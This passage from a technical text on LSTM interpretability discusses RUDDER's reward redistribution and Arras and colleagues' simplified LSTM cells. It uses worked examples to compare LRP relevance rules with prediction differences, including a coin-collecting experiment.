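The tests so far were meant to find a rule that could explain an LSTM without changing its design. The alternative is to build an LSTM that is easier to explain, an approach that began in reinforcement learning.

### Dividing a reward among earlier actions

Learning is slow when a reward arrives long after the action that earned it, because the agent (the program that chooses the actions) cannot identify that action. *RUDDER* uses an LSTM to predict the total reward, or return, of an episode, such as a whole game, and immediately gives each step its share of that prediction as a reward.

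Suppose an agent must pick up a key to open a door. If the LSTM's input shows at every step whether the agent has the key, the last step is enough to predict the return, and picking up the key gets no credit. *RUDDER* therefore gives the LSTM the changes between successive states. The key then appears in the input only when the agent picks it up, so the LSTM has to remember that event.

Errors in dividing the credit matter less here than in an explanation meant for people. *RUDDER* includes a proof that the best strategy stays the same even if the credit goes to the wrong steps, provided that a final reward makes up any difference between the predicted and actual return. A poor division can still slow learning.

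The paper's appendix discusses four ways to divide the return: setting inputs to zero, integrated gradients, LRP, and differences between successive predictions. The main experiments, on three artificial tasks and 52 Atari video games, all use prediction differences. If $F_t$ is the return that the LSTM predicts after $t$ steps, step $t$ receives

$$
F_t - F_{t-1}.
$$

If the prediction rises from 2 to 7 when the agent picks up the key and to 10 when it opens the door, these two actions receive credits of 5 and 3. The credits and the initial prediction of 2 add up to the final prediction of 10.

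The main argument for this method is that the credit it assigns to an action varies less between episodes. A prediction difference depends only on what has happened so far, whereas credit from LRP or integrated gradients can also depend on later events, many of which are random. Prediction differences can also be computed while a game is still in progress, but LRP needs the final prediction. The disadvantage is that the LSTM must predict the return well at every step, which requires extra training objectives. If the intermediate predictions are not good, the appendix recommends one of the other methods.

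*RUDDER* uses LRP for only one additional task, in which an agent can charge or discharge a device. Discharging it when full earns a reward of 10 at the end of the episode, while discharging it when empty earns 1 immediately. The LSTM for this task has five memory cells whose content cannot decrease. All of the method's runs on this task used LRP, so they provide no comparison between LRP and prediction differences.

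The success of *RUDDER* on Atari games is therefore not evidence for LRP. With its method, a standard learning algorithm learned faster on 32 of the 52 games and finished with a higher score on 29. *RUDDER* attributes most of the failures to the LSTM, which produced spurious rewards in one game.

### A memory that cannot decrease

In their 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues describe the redesigned cells in more detail. In the notation used here, the first version is

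$$
\begin{aligned}
g_t &= a_g\, \sigma(W_g x_t + b_g) \\
i_t &= \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + c_{t-1} \\
h_t &= o_t \odot a_h \tanh(c_t),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $a_g$ is 2, 3 or 4 and $a_h$ is 1, 2 or 4. The table explains the changes from a standard cell.

| Design choice | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Forget gate fixed at 1 | Early steps lose relevance at every forget gate below 1 |
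| Candidate always positive | Positive and negative content can cancel in memory |
| Negative biases on the candidate and input gate | Memory that receives only positive content can fill up when nothing important happens |
| Candidate receives only $x_t$ | Some of the candidate's relevance would go to the previous hidden state |
| Gates receive only $h_{t-1}$ | The current input could affect the score through the gates as well as the candidate |
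| Memory starts at zero | The initial memory could receive relevance that belongs to no input |

Under the signal-take-all rule, the candidate at step $t$ then receives

$$
R(g_t) = \frac{i_t \odot g_t}{\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} i_\tau \odot g_\tau} \odot R(c_T).
$$

This is the earlier formula for content that entered memory many steps ago, with every forget gate equal to 1. That formula relies on the assumption that the candidate ignores the previous hidden state, which is true here by design.

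Keeping the current input out of the gates also addresses the suspicion that larger LSTMs used their gates to store numbers in the arithmetic tests. In the redesigned cell, a number can enter memory only through the candidate, though it can still affect the gates at later steps through the hidden state.

#### Counting without cancellation

In Hao's letter counter, equal numbers of a's and b's cancel in memory, so the letters receive no relevance. Restricting cells to positive content helps because a cell can then no longer count down. The network would instead need one cell for each letter and an output layer that subtracts one count from the other.

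If each letter adds 0.46 to its cell and we omit the tanh on the cell state, the score for "aabbb" is 0.92 − 1.38 = −0.46. LRP now gives each "a" 0.46 and each "b" −0.46, as we would expect, but the network needs a second memory cell.

#### New problems with a sigmoid candidate

The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, which now affects the candidate as well as the gates. With $a_g = 2$ and no biases, an irrelevant input would produce a candidate of 1, and the input gate would add half of it to memory. After 50 such steps, the memory would be 25.

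The negative biases are meant to prevent this drift, but they have to be large enough. With biases of −1 on both the candidate and the input gate, the memory still reaches 7.2 after 50 irrelevant steps, enough to saturate the tanh. With −5 on the candidate and −4 on the gate, it reaches only 0.01. All these biases are within the ranges Arras and colleagues call typical.

A large negative bias causes another problem if the epsilon rule includes it. Suppose an input contributes 4 to the candidate's pre-activation and the bias contributes −5, so their sum is −1. The rule gives the bias 5 times the candidate's relevance and the input −4 times, which is the wrong sign for the input because it raised the candidate from 0.01 to 0.54.

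*RUDDER* avoids this error because its version of LRP leaves the bias out of the denominator, so a single input receives all of the candidate's relevance. Its preferred variant also measures each input from its lowest observed value, so that an input with a positive weight never contributes negatively. If we only need to know which step mattered, we can stop at the candidate, because it depends only on the current input and a constant bias.

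### Removing the gates

The first redesigned cell still has an output gate, which can keep stored content out of the output until a later step. A forget gate, if the cell had one, could erase that content. Either gate could let later steps change how much an earlier input contributes to the memory or the output.

Arras and colleagues want to avoid this because reinforcement learning usually assumes the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends on the current state and not on how the agent reached it. Their second version therefore removes both gates:

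$$
c_t = i_t \odot g_t + c_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = a_h \tanh(c_t).
$$

The input gate remains, so earlier events can still affect how much new content enters the memory, but nothing can erase content once it has entered.

#### When LRP and prediction differences agree

If we also omit the tanh on the cell state and use a linear output layer, signal-take-all and prediction differences give each step the same credit. Let $w_j$ be the output weight of memory cell $j$. The prediction then changes at step $t$ by

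$$
F_t - F_{t-1} = \sum_j w_j\,(c_{t,j} - c_{t-1,j}) = \sum_j w_j\, i_{t,j}\, g_{t,j}.
$$

LRP gives cell $j$ a relevance of $w_j c_{T,j}$ at the last step, and $w_j i_{t,j} g_{t,j}$ of this goes to the content from step $t$. The only exception is a cell whose memory cancels to exactly zero.

*RUDDER* uses a similar LSTM for Atari games. It has 64 memory cells, no forget or output gate, and no tanh on the cell state, which should make counting rewards easier. The candidate receives no input from other memory cells, but it is an ordinary tanh and can be negative. If the output layer is linear, LRP and prediction differences should assign similar credit to each step.

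LRP and prediction differences disagree when a tanh is applied to the cell state. Suppose two events each add 1 to a single memory cell, and the prediction is the tanh of its content. The prediction is 0.762 after the first event and 0.964 after the second, so the events' prediction differences are 0.762 and 0.202. LRP gives each event a relevance of 0.482.

LRP would have given the first event 0.762 if the second had not followed. *RUDDER* is designed to avoid this dependence on later events. However, prediction differences give two identical events different credit only because one came first, so they do not clearly explain the final score better.

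#### A cell without gates

The third version removes the input gate as well:

$$
c_t = g_t + c_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = a_h \tanh(c_t).
$$

The cell no longer multiplies a gate by a signal, so LRP needs no rule for products. Arras and colleagues say this cell redistributes relevance perfectly across the input sequence. They say it can still solve sequential problems because the candidates can learn different biases that specialise in different time steps.

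Each candidate uses the same weights and bias at every step and receives only the current input, so the final memory is a sum that does not depend on the order of the inputs. The cell can add two numbers but cannot subtract the second from the first. It can respond to order only if the input includes the time or position. The Atari LSTM, for example, receives the approximate time in the game.

#### A later use of the redesigned cell

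The version without forget and output gates is still used, though not necessarily with LRP. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) reproduces *RUDDER* as a baseline using an LSTM of this kind with 16 hidden units, which assigns credit by prediction differences.

In the test, an agent decides whether to repair a watch and learns the result 50 steps later. Selvakumar's own method uses statistical tests to find which parts of the environment the agent's actions control, and assigns credit to the decisions that affect them. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, it needed an average of 1,532 episodes to learn the task, compared with 3,327 for the LSTM method.

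This suggests that a direct test of cause and effect can work better than attribution through an LSTM when the environment is small and fully visible. Selvakumar acknowledges that this test is impractical for a language-model agent in a more complex environment. The experiment does not compare ways of dividing relevance at a gate, because the baseline does not use LRP.

### Replacing tanh

A smaller change is to keep the gates but replace tanh with the identity function or ReLU. Arras and colleagues cite *Structuring Neural Networks for More Explainable Predictions*, by Rieger, Chormai and colleagues, as an example. As explained in the section on product rules, this change makes the Taylor argument for signal-take-all exact for a single gated product.

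The benefit is mainly theoretical, because signal-take-all gives the signal all the relevance with or without a tanh. But if we replace both tanh functions with the identity and hold the gates constant, every remaining step is linear, so gradient times input gives the same result as LRP without a stabiliser. In practice, this means we can calculate relevance with a deep-learning framework's ordinary gradient tools, much as MambaLRP does.

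The Taylor argument does not apply to the redesigned cells above, because their candidates are scaled sigmoids and a product of two sigmoids has no root point. The redesign therefore simplifies the backward pass but removes the main theoretical support for signal-take-all.

A ReLU candidate might avoid this conflict. Its output is never negative, so contributions cannot cancel each other in memory, and it is zero when the pre-activation is zero, so irrelevant inputs need not cause drift. Whenever its output is nonzero, the pre-activation is positive, which also prevents the sign error described above. But the output has no upper limit, and with a forget gate fixed at 1, the memory could grow very large over a long sequence.

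### The coin-collecting experiment

Arras and colleagues tested the redesigned cell without forget and output gates on a simple game. An agent moves left or right along a line with coins and a moneybag. Coins count only if the agent collects them after finding the moneybag, and it receives the whole reward at the end. The input at each step consists of four yes-or-no values, one for the moneybag, one for a coin and one for each direction.

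They trained the LSTM to predict the return from recorded episodes and then used LRP to divide the predictions among the steps. The signal-take-all rule gave relevance to the coins but not the moneybag. The equal-split and proportional rules gave relevance to both, and to the moves that led to the moneybag.

According to Arras and colleagues, the LSTM stores the moneybag in memory and uses this information to open the input gate of a coin counter. The moneybag therefore affects the score only through a gate, and signal-take-all assigns no relevance to gates.

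#### A small version of the network

Two memory cells are enough to reproduce this result. The first stores 1 when the agent finds the moneybag, because an input gate of 0.5 multiplies a candidate of 2. The second counts coins, with a candidate of 1 for a coin and 0 otherwise. Its input gate has a pre-activation of 8m − 4, where m is the value in the first cell, so the gate is 0.018 before the agent finds the moneybag and 0.982 afterwards. We omit the tanh on the cell state, use the coin count as the score, and stop the backward pass at the candidates.

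If the agent finds the moneybag at the first step and then collects two coins, the score is 1.96.

| Receives relevance | Signal-take-all | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Moneybag | 0 | 0.98 |
| First coin | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Second coin | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Bias of the moneybag cell's input gate | 0 | 0.98 |
| Bias of the coin counter's input gate | 0 | −0.98 |
| Total | 1.96 | 1.96 |

Without the moneybag, the score would be only 0.04, so a relevance of zero is misleading if we want to know which events earned the reward. The equal split gives the moneybag half of the score and each coin a quarter. These shares are almost the same as the Shapley values with a baseline of zero.

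The close match depends partly on the weights we chose. If the counter's gate had a weight of 5 and a bias of −1, its value after the moneybag would be the same, but the moneybag would receive only 0.61. The equal split can therefore identify an event that acts through a gate, but the amount of relevance it assigns to that event is not reliable.

The example also shows how relevance can get trapped. The first step has no previous hidden state to receive the input gate's relevance, so that relevance stays with the bias. Arras and colleagues also found that a small amount of relevance remained in the LSTM, particularly through the input gate at the first step.

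#### Why the ranking reversed

In the arithmetic test, signal-take-all succeeded and the other rules failed. The coin experiment gave the opposite result for at least two reasons. First, it includes an event that matters only because it opens a gate. Second, the redesigned cell has no forget gate, so the equal split no longer halves a memory's direct relevance at every step.

The redesign also keeps each factor's share under the proportional rule between 0 and 1, because gates and candidates are always positive and cannot cancel when added. The shares still depend on the scale of the candidate, which is arbitrary.

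The experiment is good evidence that signal-take-all can miss an important event in a trained network, but weak evidence about how often this happens, because Arras and colleagues show individual sequences and do not report averages over many episodes. In one sequence, the agent collects coins without the moneybag, and the coins receive no relevance under any of the three rules. This is a weak test because the correct return is zero, so there should be little relevance to distribute.

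They also did not measure how well an agent learns from the redistributed rewards. With signal-take-all, the agent would get no reward for finding the moneybag until it collected coins later, so part of the delay that *RUDDER* is meant to remove would remain.

Training might solve this problem without changing the product rule. If the LSTM has to predict the final return at every step, its prediction should rise when the agent finds the moneybag. In a cell without forget and output gates, the prediction can change only when new content enters memory, and signal-take-all gives relevance to that content. The chapter does not report a test of this.

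### The cost of a simpler network

Arras and colleagues say that the simplified LSTM could solve the same problems as a standard one but may need more memory cells. They leave controlled experiments on its learning ability to future work. The letter counter above needs twice as many cells, but adding cells is not always enough. A single layer of gateless cells, however large, cannot subtract two numbers if the input contains no information about their order.

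Removing the forget gate may also reduce accuracy. Greff and colleagues found that this gate is one of the most critical parts of the cell. A memory that never clears suits short episodes with a few important events better than long texts whose subject keeps changing. Developers should compare the accuracy of the simplified and standard networks on their own task before switching.

An explanation of the simplified network does not explain the standard LSTM, even if both are equally accurate. Two networks can make the same predictions by relying on different inputs, particularly when several inputs carry the same information. For example, if a hospital already uses a standard LSTM, training a simplified network will not show why the existing one recommended a treatment. The hospital would have to use the simplified network to make its decisions for the explanations to apply to them.

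*RUDDER* does not have this problem, because its LSTM is used only to divide the reward. The researchers have no earlier network to explain, so they can choose whichever design gives the agent the most useful credit.
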